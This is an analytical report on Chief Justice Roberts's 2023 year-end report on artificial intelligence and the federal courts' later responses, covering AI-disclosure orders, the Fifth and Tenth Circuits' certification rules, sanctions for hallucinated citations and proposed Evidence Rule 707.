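# Chief Justice Roberts's 2023 report on artificial intelligence and the federal courts' later AI policy

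## What Roberts's 2023 report said about AI

On 31 December 2023, John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, devoted his annual report on the federal courts to artificial intelligence (AI). It was his nineteenth since taking office in 2005, according to U.S. Courts' *Chief Justice Roberts Issues 2023 Year-End Report* (2023). Near the end, he predicted that human judges "will be around for a while" and, with equal confidence, that AI would significantly affect judicial work, especially in the trial courts. In *AI won’t displace human judges, but will affect judiciary*, published that day on the legal news site SCOTUSblog, Amy Howe also highlighted his assurance to the public that committees of the federal judiciary would consider how people use AI in litigation.

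In the three years since Chief Justice Roberts's report, the federal courts have drafted an evidence rule on machine output, set up a task force and sent interim guidance to judges. The report may not account for all of this, because individual judges had begun ordering lawyers to disclose their use of AI months before he wrote it, and a year-end report has no legal force.

### What a year-end report can do

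The chief justice publishes a year-end report each 31 December, which is not binding. Traditionally it contained reflections on the state of the judiciary, figures on the courts' workload and a few recommendations. Since 2009 Roberts has mostly offered historical anecdotes instead, according to Talking Points Memo's *John Roberts Thinks 2025 Was a Banner Year for the Constitution*. The law professor Steve Vladeck writes in *201. Who is the Chief Justice's Audience?* that Roberts, unlike his two immediate predecessors, no longer uses the report to ask Congress for anything.

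The Judicial Conference sets policy for the federal courts. Its 26 judges, drawn from the appeals and trial courts, meet twice a year with the Chief Justice presiding, and it works through committees. A separate agency, the Administrative Office, runs the courts' administration. The Chief Justice appoints the committee members and the director of the Administrative Office, which gives him influence over both bodies that his year-end report does not.

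Lawyers in federal court must follow rules set at several levels. A single judge can issue a standing order that applies only to that judge's cases, either all of them or a class of them. The judges of a trial court, or of a circuit (one of the 13 appeals courts above the 94 trial courts), can adopt a local rule that covers everyone who files in that court, after giving the public notice and a chance to comment. National rules, such as the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure and the Federal Rules of Evidence, apply across the country, and local rules may not contradict them.

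A national rule normally takes two to three years to make, and a draft can fail at any stage, while a judge can issue a standing order in an afternoon. An advisory committee of judges, practising lawyers and academics drafts the rule; for evidence, this is the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, or Evidence Committee. The Standing Committee, which reviews every proposed change to the national rules, decides whether to publish the draft, and the public then usually has six months to comment. The advisory committee reconsiders the draft in light of the comments and, if it still wants the rule, asks the Standing Committee to approve it and pass it to the Judicial Conference, which can recommend it to the Supreme Court. The Court sends the rules it adopts to Congress by 1 May, and they take effect on 1 December unless Congress passes a law to reject, change or delay them.

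When Roberts published his report, courts were already addressing AI through measures they could adopt quickly. Several judges had standing orders on it, and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was taking comments on a proposed local rule. No national rule on AI existed.

### From the typewriter to the chatbot

Roberts discussed earlier technologies before turning to AI. He opened the 13-page report with the New Deal campaign to bring electricity to farms, for which federal agents signed up farmers to co-operatives at $5 each, and then gave several pages to office machinery. He began with the typewriter that became famous as the Remington, first manufactured in 1873, and Justice David Brewer's 1905 description of his law clerk as a typewriter or fountain pen for the judge's use. He went on to the photocopier, the Wang computer that Justice Lewis Powell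 rented, the Court's Atex text-processing system, personal computers, and the electronic filing system known as CM/ECF, which he credited with "a seismic shift in efficiency". He conceded that the judiciary is slow to change, as The Indiana Lawyer's *AI latest technological frontier impacting judiciary* recounts, but pointed out that courts moved hearings online immediately during the pandemic and kept some of the innovations afterwards.

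The lesson of Roberts's history is that courts are slow to adopt new tools, but do adopt them, and still have judges afterward. The history is selective. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and typographer who has helped bring class actions against AI companies over their training data, noticed that the only failed technology in it is the Paige Compositor, a typesetting machine that cost Mark Twain a fortune. Crime and Justice News' *Roberts Report Cites AI Issues, Ignores Supreme Court Controversy* pointed out that Roberts also didn't mention that the federal courts had already ended a pandemic change that let the public and the press follow proceedings by phone or internet. The history is also an imperfect precedent for AI, because a language model proposes the words, and sometimes the reasons, while a typewriter puts on paper what a judge has already decided to write.

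Roberts first defined AI as algorithms combined with enormous data sets to solve problems, and gave household examples such as the phone that recognises its owner's face. He wrote that law professors had found, with "both awe and angst", that AI could earn Bs on law school assignments and pass the bar exam. He thought legal research might soon be unimaginable without it.

Among AI's benefits, Roberts dwelt on access to justice. Courts have a monopoly on many kinds of relief, such as a discharge in bankruptcy, which only a federal judge can grant. Someone who can't afford a lawyer could use AI tools at home to find the right form, learn how to fill it in and find out where to take it. Roberts was describing help with paperwork, not adjudication, so it is a stretch for Butterick to read this as a hint that poorer people would get a lesser justice dispensed by AI. Butterick also asked whether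 the vendor, the litigant or a court that recommended the tool is to blame if it gives a bankrupt person damaging advice. That question is harder to dismiss, and Roberts did not address it.

Roberts then turned to AI's risks, which he said called for "caution and humility". The best known was hallucination, in which an AI system presents false output as fact, such as a citation to a nonexistent case. Lawyers had filed briefs with such citations during 2023, which Roberts called "always a bad idea". Days before his report appeared, it emerged that Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, had given his own defence counsel fake cases from an AI tool. Butterick objected that Roberts treated hallucination as a flaw in one application, when it affects all language models because they produce plausible text whether or not it is true. Butterick has the stronger argument here. In a May 2026 webinar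 hosted by the University of Houston Law Center (2026), the legal scholar Michael Livermore was still presenting hallucination rates for both general-purpose models and commercial legal products.

Roberts also raised concerns about confidentiality. The law shields many communications between lawyer and client from disclosure, but a client can lose that privilege by sharing them with outsiders, and some scholars worried that typing confidential facts into an AI tool might count as sharing. In criminal cases, courts already used software to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. Roberts noted concerns about reliability, bias, and due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Finally, he wrote that studies show a persistent "human-AI fairness gap", meaning that people regard human decisions, flaws included, as "fairer than whatever the machine spits out".

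### Line calls and grey areas

Roberts used tennis to explain why courts still need human judges. Many professional tournaments have replaced line judges with optical systems that decide whether a 130-mile-an-hour serve was in or out. Those calls require millimetre precision and leave no room for discretion. But "legal determinations often involve gray areas that still require application of human judgment", he wrote. A judge has to gauge the sincerity of a defendant's allocution, the statement a defendant may make before sentencing, and much can depend on a shaking hand or a moment's hesitation. Appeals judges often ask whether a lower court abused its discretion, or how the law should develop in a new area. AI draws largely on existing information, which Roberts thought could inform such decisions but not make them.

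Roberts had used a different sport at his 2005 confirmation hearing, where he compared judges to baseball umpires calling balls and strikes, as Mark Sherman (2024) noted in the Associated Press article *John Roberts’ annual report for the Supreme Court*. A good camera could call balls and strikes, but judging involves more than that.

The premise about grey areas is sound, but it doesn't show that machines can't do the work. A line call in tennis has one right answer, while a discretionary ruling often has a range of acceptable answers, which is why an appeals court will uphold a sentence it would not have chosen itself. A range is, if anything, easier to hit than a single answer, and a machine could land within it as often as judges do. But tennis officials can measure the cameras' accuracy against the line judges' and switch if the cameras do better. Nobody can make that comparison for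 rulings that have no agreed right answer, so accuracy alone can't justify handing them over to machines.

The remaining question is who has the authority to choose among the acceptable answers and who is accountable for the choice. A judge holds a public office, gives reasons and can be reversed. That is a better argument for human judges than the one from tennis, and it would hold however much machines improved. Roberts relied more on trust. He wrote that most people still trust humans more than machines to read the clues in a courtroom, and the fairness gap is also a finding about perception. Public acceptance matters to courts, but perceptions change, and Roberts qualified his claim with "at least at present". The law firm Mintz (2024) accordingly summarised his position as being that human judges are indispensable for the time being.

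Roberts's strongest claim about ability is that judges can learn something from a defendant's shaking hand. This helps his case only if judges read the hand correctly, and a trembling defendant may be remorseful or merely frightened. Butterick agreed that presentation carries meaning beyond the words, but expected someone to sell an AI successor to the lie detector that claims to read it more reliably. Roberts also said that AI relies largely on existing information, but judges do too when they follow precedent. Butterick took Roberts's side here and went further, arguing that if the country legalised marijuana next week, every AI system would be wrong about the subject until its makers retrained it. That objection is out of date, because current systems can look up new law as they answer. Roberts's point still applies to how the law should develop, because deciding that means choosing between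 ends, which raises the question of who has the authority to choose.

Butterick's main complaint about the analogy was that engineers build line-calling systems for one purpose and tune them for factual correctness, and that today's popular AI models are nothing like this. If so, the comparison reversed the weaknesses of 2023's chatbots. They wrote fluently when there was no right answer to check, but they embarrassed lawyers by getting wrong whether a case existed, which is as plain a question as whether a ball touched the line.

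In The Nation (2024), Elie Mystal criticized Roberts's praise for human judgment in his comparison with AI. Mystal argued that the Supreme Court decides contested questions in whichever way suits Republicans, conservative Christians or the rich, so the praise is unconvincing there. His argument is polemical, and it concerns the nine justices, while Roberts was thinking mostly of trial judges. But discretion also allows a judge's leanings to influence decisions, and Roberts addressed that only with a phrase about flaws.

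Rule 1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure calls for the "just, speedy, and inexpensive" resolution of cases, and Roberts wrote that many AI applications "indisputably" help with that. Butterick asked for the evidence. Roberts ended by saying that courts would need to consider the proper uses of AI in litigation. He welcomed the involvement of several Judicial Conference committees, including those on court administration and case management, on cybersecurity, and on the rules of practice and procedure, but he didn't set a deadline or propose a rule. The committees did take up AI, as he had predicted, but by November 2026 officials were moving closer to shelving the rulemaking project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

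### Reception

Much of the coverage was about what Roberts had left out. He did not mention the series of news stories in 2023 about undisclosed travel and hospitality, most of them about Justice Clarence Thomas, or the code of conduct, its first, that the Court adopted in response. Bloomberg Government's *Chief Justice Roberts Touts AI in Annual Report Avoiding Ethics* (2023) explained the omission by saying that the Court and its members tend to ignore or play down criticism. Joe Patrice of the legal news site Above the Law reported that Gabe Roth of Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for judicial ethics reform, had circulated proposals in advance because he assumed the report would be about ethics. Patrice called the year-end report a "taxpayer-funded blog post" and thought its treatment of AI might have been acceptable in 2014.

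Some of this criticism is unfair. Critics also complained that the report didn't mention the Trump cases, but as Sherman pointed out, justices almost never discuss matters that may come before them. That doesn't excuse the report's silence on ethics. But Roberts wrote that he uses the report to address a major issue for the whole federal court system, and one could argue that AI fits that description better than the travel of a few justices. Patrice replied that the ethical scandals ran through the judiciary "from top to bottom". Clay Calvert (2024), in *Calling Balls and Strikes on Artificial Intelligence with Justice Roberts*, was kinder about such reports, saying that they often address timely issues and connect them with historical parallels.

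Butterick's criticism was more useful because he went through the AI passages line by line. He thought Roberts was looking down "the wrong end of the telescope". Roberts started from typewriters and imagined AI being used by judges, who are trained to question its output, but judges are a tiny share of the people who use the courts. Butterick expected the trouble to come from lawyers and litigants filing AI-assisted documents that mix truth and invention, which clerks, judges and opposing counsel would then have to sort out. He compared the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests knocks out a website, and faulted Roberts for proposing no defences. He thought mediocre AI and mediocre lawyers would be enough to cause the problem, even without malice or better technology.

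He added his own prediction that within three years some court would publish a decision containing a hallucinated citation that every human check had missed, and that later readers would reasonably trust the published opinion and turn the fake holding into a real one. He later appended an order whose writer had found the authorities in an AI-assisted brief persuasive, looked them up only out of curiosity, and discovered that they did not exist.

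### Roberts on AI since 2023

Roberts has not devoted another year-end report to AI. His 2024 report was about threats to judicial independence, and the Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) was about the Declaration of Independence. The 2026 report is due on 31 December.

Roberts has since returned to the subject. At Georgetown University's law school on 12 May 2025, he told graduating students that the skills of a good lawyer "evolve", and Georgetown Law's *A ‘Basic Proposition’* (2025) lists the ability to work with AI among the changes he had in mind. On 17 March 2026, Lee Rosenthal, a federal trial judge who once chaired the Standing Committee, interviewed him at Rice University in Houston. According to Rice University's *Inside the court*, he said people thinking of law school should realise that "it's going to be a different job". Lawyers once sent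 a junior to research a question, he said, but the instruction would now be to ask AI. He added that AI will make mistakes, but that young lawyers do too.

That is a more relaxed view of error than the one he took in 2023. Butterick had already rejected the same argument, arguing that it ignores automation bias, the tendency to give a result extra weight because a machine produced it. Roberts seems to have this bias in mind too. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts* (2026), he suggested at Rice that judges will need a "great deal of courage" to disagree with what AI says. In 2023 he had asked whether AI could replace judges. The newer worry is that judges will defer to it, which arguments from grey areas do not prevent.

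Rosenthal also asked Roberts how he runs the Judicial Conference. He said he keeps to his own role because trial judges know more about evidence than he ever will, and he treats the rules they propose as the product of their expertise. By that account, the committees he named in 2023 were not waiting for his direction on AI. The same Volokh Conspiracy post reports that judges have over the years described him differently, saying he runs the Conference "with an iron fist" and permits no discussion of anything off the agenda. Both accounts could be true, since a chairman can tightly control a meeting and still let others draft evidence rules.

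## Judges' disclosure orders and the Fifth Circuit's abandoned rule

When Roberts called citing nonexistent cases "always a bad idea", the best-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit in New York over an injury on an international flight. The plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing seven cases that ChatGPT had made up, according to Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod's Fifth Circuit opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). One of the seven listed a real Fifth Circuit judge, Patrick Higginbotham, on its panel. According to a law firm's summary in public comments that the Fifth Circuit (2024) released, the lawyers stood by the cases after the court questioned them and admitted the truth only when they faced sanctions. On 22 June 2023 the judge found bad faith, imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to notify each judge named as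 the author of a fake opinion.

The judge could do this without a rule about AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing vouches for its legal and factual basis and can be sanctioned if that basis is lacking. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

Some judges wanted to warn people in advance anyway. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued his standing order in May 2023, according to Texas Lawbook, before the *Mata* sanctions. Everyone appearing before him, with or without a lawyer, had to certify at the outset either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a human would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Starr explained that these systems "make stuff up" and, unlike lawyers, have sworn no oath. By November 2023, at least 14 federal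 trial courts had adopted some form of AI rule, according to LawNext's *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court* (2023).

### What the orders demand

The orders differ in what they require, which tools they cover and the penalties for ignoring them. Starr's order covered generative AI, naming ChatGPT, Harvey.AI and Google Bard as examples, and he would strike any filing from a party who had not filed the certificate. Under a local rule his district has since adopted, a brief prepared using generative AI must disclose this on its first page under a separate heading, and the judge can require the party to identify the parts AI prepared (Yeary 2026). This disclosure doesn't show whether anyone checked the output.

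Other courts prohibit AI in filings. Yeary's example is the Western District of North Carolina, which doubted the technology's reliability. The Eastern District of Texas requires verification but not disclosure. According to Sidley (2026), it used to require only unrepresented filers to verify computer-generated content, but on 1 December 2025 it extended the duty to lawyers, with Rule 11 as the standard. One of its magistrate judges, John Love, also requires a certificate with every filing disclosing whether the filer used generative AI.

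The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel has perhaps the most lenient order. Filers are responsible for their content however they produced it, and they need not disclose AI use. If a document contains false material that apparently came from generative AI, the panel strikes it and gives the party 14 days to file a corrected one. This is a sensible response to error because the court gets an accurate document, but a lawyer might reasonably conclude that a first mistake will go unpunished. To discourage that conclusion, the panel reminds filers that the bankruptcy version of Rule 11 still applies.

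Courts were still adding requirements in 2026. A disclosure and certification form took effect on 1 January in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California (*Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings*, 2025). Judge Gabriel Fuentes, however, withdrew his order as unnecessary and burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Additions seem to outnumber withdrawals, and a lawyer who practises in several courts has to check each court's requirements, and often each judge's.

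### The Fifth Circuit's proposal

The Fifth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider a rule of this kind. It posted its proposal on 21 November 2023, nearly six weeks before Roberts's report, and took comments until 4 January 2024.

Lawyers filing a brief in the Fifth Circuit already attached a certificate of compliance, Form 6, which covers matters such as word count and typeface. The court's *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* proposed adding a sentence to the rule and an item with two boxes to the form. Filers would tick one box to certify that they had used no generative AI program in drafting the document, or the other to certify that they had used one and that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, including citations and legal analysis, and approved it. The requirement would apply to unrepresented filers as well as lawyers. If the certificate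 contained a material misrepresentation, the court could strike the document and sanction the person who signed it.

Many commenters thought the rule redundant. Brian King, a New Orleans lawyer, wrote that a lazy lawyer could always paste in text from a stranger's brief, and compared AI court rules to pet rocks and fidget spinners. Joshua Cottle of San Antonio argued that Rule 11 already covered the problem, and appended a version of the same argument that he had produced with ChatGPT. Rule 11 is a trial court rule, however. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, identified the appellate equivalents in its *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024). Rule 46(c) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure lets a court discipline an attorney for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar", and Rule 38 lets it award damages and costs for a frivolous appeal.

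Fake citations also long predate chatbots. Carolyn Elefant, a Maryland lawyer, quoted a footnote from a 1972 Supreme Court case about a prisoner who cited *Aesop v. Fables* and *Dogood v. The Planet Earth* when he ran short of real authorities. Other prisoners began citing his fake cases.

Redundancy alone is a weak objection. Lawyers already certify on Form 6 that they obeyed a word limit that binds them anyway, apparently without complaint. Redundancy matters only if the extra certificate does harm, and the commenters' better arguments were about harm.

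Much of the criticism of the Fifth Circuit's proposed rule concerned the phrase "used in drafting". Andrew Gould, a Houston appellate lawyer, had been trying out Westlaw's AI search and reading the cases it found, and could not tell which box he would have to tick. Elefant had used Casetext's traditional search and could not find out whether it involved AI. The Institute for Justice imagined one lawyer putting an AI-written sentence in a research memo and a colleague copying it into a brief without knowing its source. Andrew Lee of the firm Jones Walker pointed out that the phrase would cover a lawyer who asked AI to summarise an opponent's brief but used none of the summary. Read literally, the second box might even require that lawyer to check the discarded summary.

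The Institute for Justice also worried that the rule would deter good uses of AI. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to write a whole motion would tick the same box as one who has written the motion and asks for help making a section clearer. The second lawyer, fearing a sceptical judge, might give up a useful tool or lie, since light editing is almost impossible to detect. David Coale and a co-author warned in Texas Lawbook of satellite litigation, or side disputes about compliance with the rule. Elefant feared that judges who could ask whether a lawyer used AI would soon ask for the prompts, which the law protects as a lawyer's work product.

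Lee also used Roberts's year-end report to argue against regulation. In a letter dated four days after the report, he wrote that the proposal was "out of sync with leading voices in the judiciary" and cited Roberts's view that AI would help courts resolve cases justly, quickly and cheaply. This was a selective reading, because Roberts had also urged caution and humility.

Gary Sasso, who ran the law firm Carlton Fields, thought the rule was "almost worse than no policy at all" because it was too lenient. He wrote that a junior lawyer could confirm that every case in an AI-written brief existed without learning of relevant cases it had omitted. He based much of his argument on the claim that generative AI cannot think, which now looks weak. His point about omissions has held up better, and neither box addressed it. Alan Goldstein, a California lawyer, objected that the draft required only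 "a human" to do the checking, even when a party had a lawyer who should do it.

### Who needs a certificate?

Peter Wechsler, a Miami lawyer, supported the rule but relied mostly on attached articles to argue for it. A better argument concerns people who have no lawyer. Lawyers have sworn an oath and can lose their licences. Unrepresented filers may not know about Rule 11 or that a chatbot can invent a case, and courts cannot discipline them under Rule 46(c), which covers only attorneys. A line on a form that unrepresented filers already have to sign would warn them before they make a mistake. The Eastern District of Texas apparently saw some merit in this, since its verification duty at first applied only to unrepresented filers.

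Legal scholars had the opposite worry, that AI orders would put up more barriers for people representing themselves, according to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. Both worries could be right. Telling people to check their citations is a lower barrier than asking them which software counts as generative AI, with sanctions for a wrong answer.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in San Antonio, and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo proposed wording that would warn lawyers to check their filings without mentioning AI or asking whether they had used it. Filers would certify that someone had reviewed all citations and legal analysis for accuracy, whatever tools they had used. Rodriguez and Grossman cited a 2023 article in the journal *Judicature* by Grossman, the former federal judge Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown, who questioned whether disclosure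 and certification were necessary and argued that Rule 11 was enough to hold lawyers accountable. The proposed wording would have met nearly every objection to the court's rule except redundancy, which was the weakest.

In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the Fifth Circuit declined to adopt a special rule on AI "at this time". The judges reminded everyone to check their filings carefully and added that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offence. Grimm called the decision not to adopt a rule a wise choice. The notice is undated, but Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024), published on Tuesday 11 June, reported that the court had posted it on Monday, so the date is 10 June, not the 12 June given in King & Spalding's *U.S. Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment* (2024).

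In the same notice, the court cited Appellate Rule 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns bankruptcy appeals. Elrod's 2026 opinion instead cites Rule 46(b)(1)(B), presumably the rule the court meant. Elrod also misdated the creation of the subcommittee behind the proposal, writing that the court appointed it in spring 2024, months after the proposal appeared.

### One invented case under both sets of rules

Suppose a lawyer files a brief in the Fifth Circuit that relies on a case a chatbot invented, and she never looked it up. Under the proposed rule, she would have ticked a box certifying either that she had not used AI or that she had checked its output. Either statement would have been false, and the court could have struck the brief and sanctioned her. Under the existing rules, the court orders her to explain herself and can then discipline her under Rule 46(c) or its inherent power to punish abuse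 of the judicial process, so she ends up in much the same trouble. The certificate would have reminded her to check just before she filed. It would also have given the court a second false statement, besides the invented case, that would be harder to pass off as carelessness.

A lawyer who copied a fake case from someone else's brief without using AI could truthfully certify that she used none, and she would have violated only her existing duties. Another lawyer might find real cases with an AI research tool, read every one, and tick the no-AI box because she thought of the tool as a search engine. Her brief would be sound, but her certificate would arguably be false, and whether that falsehood was "material" could become one of the side disputes that Coale predicted.

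The Fifth Circuit faced an actual case of this kind in *Fletcher*. A trial judge had sanctioned a lawyer for suing without even a minimal investigation, and Heather Hersh, from the same firm, signed the reply brief in his appeal. The appeals court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in the brief. Most of the fabricated quotations were attributed to real cases, which Elrod noted is now more common than inventing a case and harder to spot.

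When the judges asked Hersh to explain, she said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. When they asked again, she admitted using it, but only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her, because they had searched the case summaries on the free legal sites she named and found none of the bad quotations. On 18 February 2026 they ordered her to pay $2,500, relying on Rule 46(c) and their inherent power, and said they would probably have imposed less if she had been forthcoming.

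A certificate would have given the court a signed answer about AI from the start and might have saved it some investigation. But Hersh misled the judges when they asked her directly, so she might not have been truthful on a certificate either. In June 2025, in a case where a magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly, she had already signed something weightier than a certificate, a sworn statement that her firm had taken measures to reinforce diligence and candour. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later.

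### Sanctions since, and the Tenth Circuit's rule

Elrod wrote that the court had dropped its proposal because it thought existing rules were sufficient to deter misconduct. Her own opinion makes that hard to believe. She cited 239 American cases in which lawyers submitted AI hallucinations, from a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. She also listed 11 examples from courts within her circuit and called the problem one "that is getting worse—not better". The existing rules allowed the court to punish Hersh, but they had not deterred her or many others. This doesn't show that certificates would have worked better, and Elrod did not compare courts that require them with courts that don't.

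Other appeals courts also used general rules to punish lawyers in 2026. The Tenth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer under Rule 38 for a brief with seven cases invented by ChatGPT. She said she had not meant to mislead anyone, but the rule's test is objective, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* explains. The Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers under the same rule for more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

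In March a divided Third Circuit reprimanded a Pennsylvania lawyer whose brief included AI-generated summaries of eight Drug Enforcement Administration decisions. According to Tort Talk's *AI Hallucinations Appear in a Third Circuit Matter* (2026), a non-lawyer had supplied the summaries. That resembles the memo problem the Institute for Justice had raised, except that in its example the lawyers had confirmed that everything was accurate. A certificate about AI would have required the lawyer to report on a tool somebody else had used, while one about checking would have required him to report on his own work.

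Penalties in the trial courts vary widely. A Delaware magistrate judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers but spared the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A New York judge who had already imposed case-terminating sanctions ordered the lawyer who filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

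The Tenth Circuit decided that punishing people afterwards was not enough, and in September 2026 it proposed a certification rule for lawyers and unrepresented parties. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but that the court kept seeing AI-generated material from people who had not, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The Fifth Circuit had heard the same point about existing duties and taken it as a reason to abandon its own rule. The Tenth Circuit took comments until 18 October and posted the final rule on 20 November, becoming the first of the 13 federal appeals courts to adopt one.

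Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from the start of 2027, filers in the Tenth Circuit must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. This is closer to what Rodriguez and Grossman suggested than to the Fifth Circuit's two boxes, because the filer vouches for the checking. But Henderson also describes the rule as one for filings that use AI, and if the duty depends on that, the question of what counts as use will arise again. The penalties are heavier than those in the Fifth Circuit's draft. The court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, or dismiss the appeal or rule against it. It can also impose monetary sanctions or make the filer pay some of the other side's legal fees. Losing an issue or an appeal hurts the client, who may not have known how the lawyer wrote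 the brief.

The rule also comes as the problem may be easing. Henderson reports that Charlotin has found fewer cases of hallucinated citations worldwide this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. If the numbers keep falling in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the Tenth Circuit's certificate contributed.

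## The proposed evidence rule on machine-generated output

AI output offered as evidence, such as a match between a suspect's face and a blurry photograph, is harder for a judge to check than a suspicious case citation, which the judge can look up. The Evidence Committee has been considering this problem since its fall 2023 meeting, according to an April 2026 memo in the U.S. Courts agenda book by Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor who drafts the committee's rules as its reporter. Roberts's report therefore cannot have started the project, although it welcomed the rules committees' involvement.

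### Reliability and authenticity

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony, and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert* made judges screen that testimony for reliability. Under both, a party must persuade the judge that its expert more likely than not used sufficient data and sound methods.

If the expert relied on software, the judge will also ask about the software. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a Delaware patent case that Capra cites, a damages expert had used two commercial tools to value patents. He could not explain how one of them calculated its scores. He understood the other but gave all its inputs equal weight, including the number of inventors, without explaining how they related to a patent's value. The judge excluded his testimony. In a New York state case, *Matter of Weber*, an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft Copilot and could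 not remember what he had typed. The court tried Copilot, got a different figure each time from the same prompt, and found the expert's calculations untrustworthy.

Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers machine output without an expert. The party must still authenticate the output, but Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that the process gives accurate results. Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate instead of a witness.

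*United States v. Gafford* (8th Cir. 2025) shows how little proof of reliability Rule 901(b)(9) can require. A woman named Karen, whose mail was not arriving, mailed an Apple AirTag (a small tracking device) to her brother as a test, and it reached him. She then mailed the device to her own address and tracked it to Gafford's home. A jury convicted him of delaying and embezzling mail. He argued that Karen could not explain how an AirTag works, but the court held that her testimony was enough to establish its reliability under the rule. Capra called this "exactly the kind of case" to expect if Rule 702's standards do not apply.

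The example is awkward for him because a trial run is a reasonable, if small, test of a tracking device, and few people would think the court ruled wrongly. A similar foundation would be more worrying for software meant to identify a stranger.

Some judges already require more. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug trafficking case in New York, the government offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had taken from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone network. It supported them only with a certificate stating that someone had copied the files from a storage medium. The defendant's experts thought AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets. The judge treated the problem as one of authenticity and refused to admit them without a further showing that they were accurate. Capra acknowledged that this approach arguably met the concerns behind his rule, but he thought it risky to rely on the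 authenticity test, which is not about reliability, and suggested that the judge may have misapplied it.

One alternative would be to abolish Rule 901(b)(9), which blurs the line between authenticity and reliability by treating accurate results as part of authentication. Capra warned in October 2025 that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simpler machine evidence, according to the Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

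### Four tests for a face match

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 because it did not want to amend Rule 702, which covers all kinds of experts and had changed as recently as 2023.

The version published in August 2025, which Mondaq's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* quotes, has two sentences. If a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply had a witness testified to the same thing, the court may admit the evidence only if it meets the four requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d). The second sentence exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments". The four requirements are that the evidence:

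- will help the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, to understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
- reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a federal civil suit in Missouri, Gatlin alleged that St. Louis police had arrested and jailed him largely because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The database consisted mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in the software. In 2025 the court held that he had adequately pleaded a failure-to-train claim against the police department.

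Suppose prosecutors had put Gatlin on trial and offered the match through the officer who ran the search. Her testimony that she uploaded a photograph and the software returned his name might well be enough to authenticate the printout. Rule 707 would probably apply, because a human examiner who compared the two faces and declared a match would be giving an expert opinion.

The match would help the jury if it was right, since the dispute is about who committed the crime. The data are a bigger problem, because if the real culprit had never received a traffic ticket, he might not be in the database, and the software could only return the closest face among those in it. To show that the method was reliable, prosecutors would need its error rate on photographs of similar quality and on people like Gatlin, preferably measured by someone other than the vendor. Finally, they would have to show that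 the officer had applied the method properly. She might remember whether she cropped the picture, or whether Gatlin was the software's first result or its tenth, but without training she could not say whether either mattered. If prosecutors offered only her testimony to support the match, the judge should exclude it.

Rule 707 would not have kept Gatlin out of jail, however. It governs what a jury hears at trial, and police can arrest someone based on inadmissible evidence.

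### Objections and redrafts

The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and took comments until 16 February. Five witnesses testified at the first hearing, where lawyers were sceptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026). According to the minutes attached to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by the committee's chair, federal trial judge Jesse Furman, the committee had received 59 written comments on Rule 707 by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it subject to revisions, and 27 opposed it.

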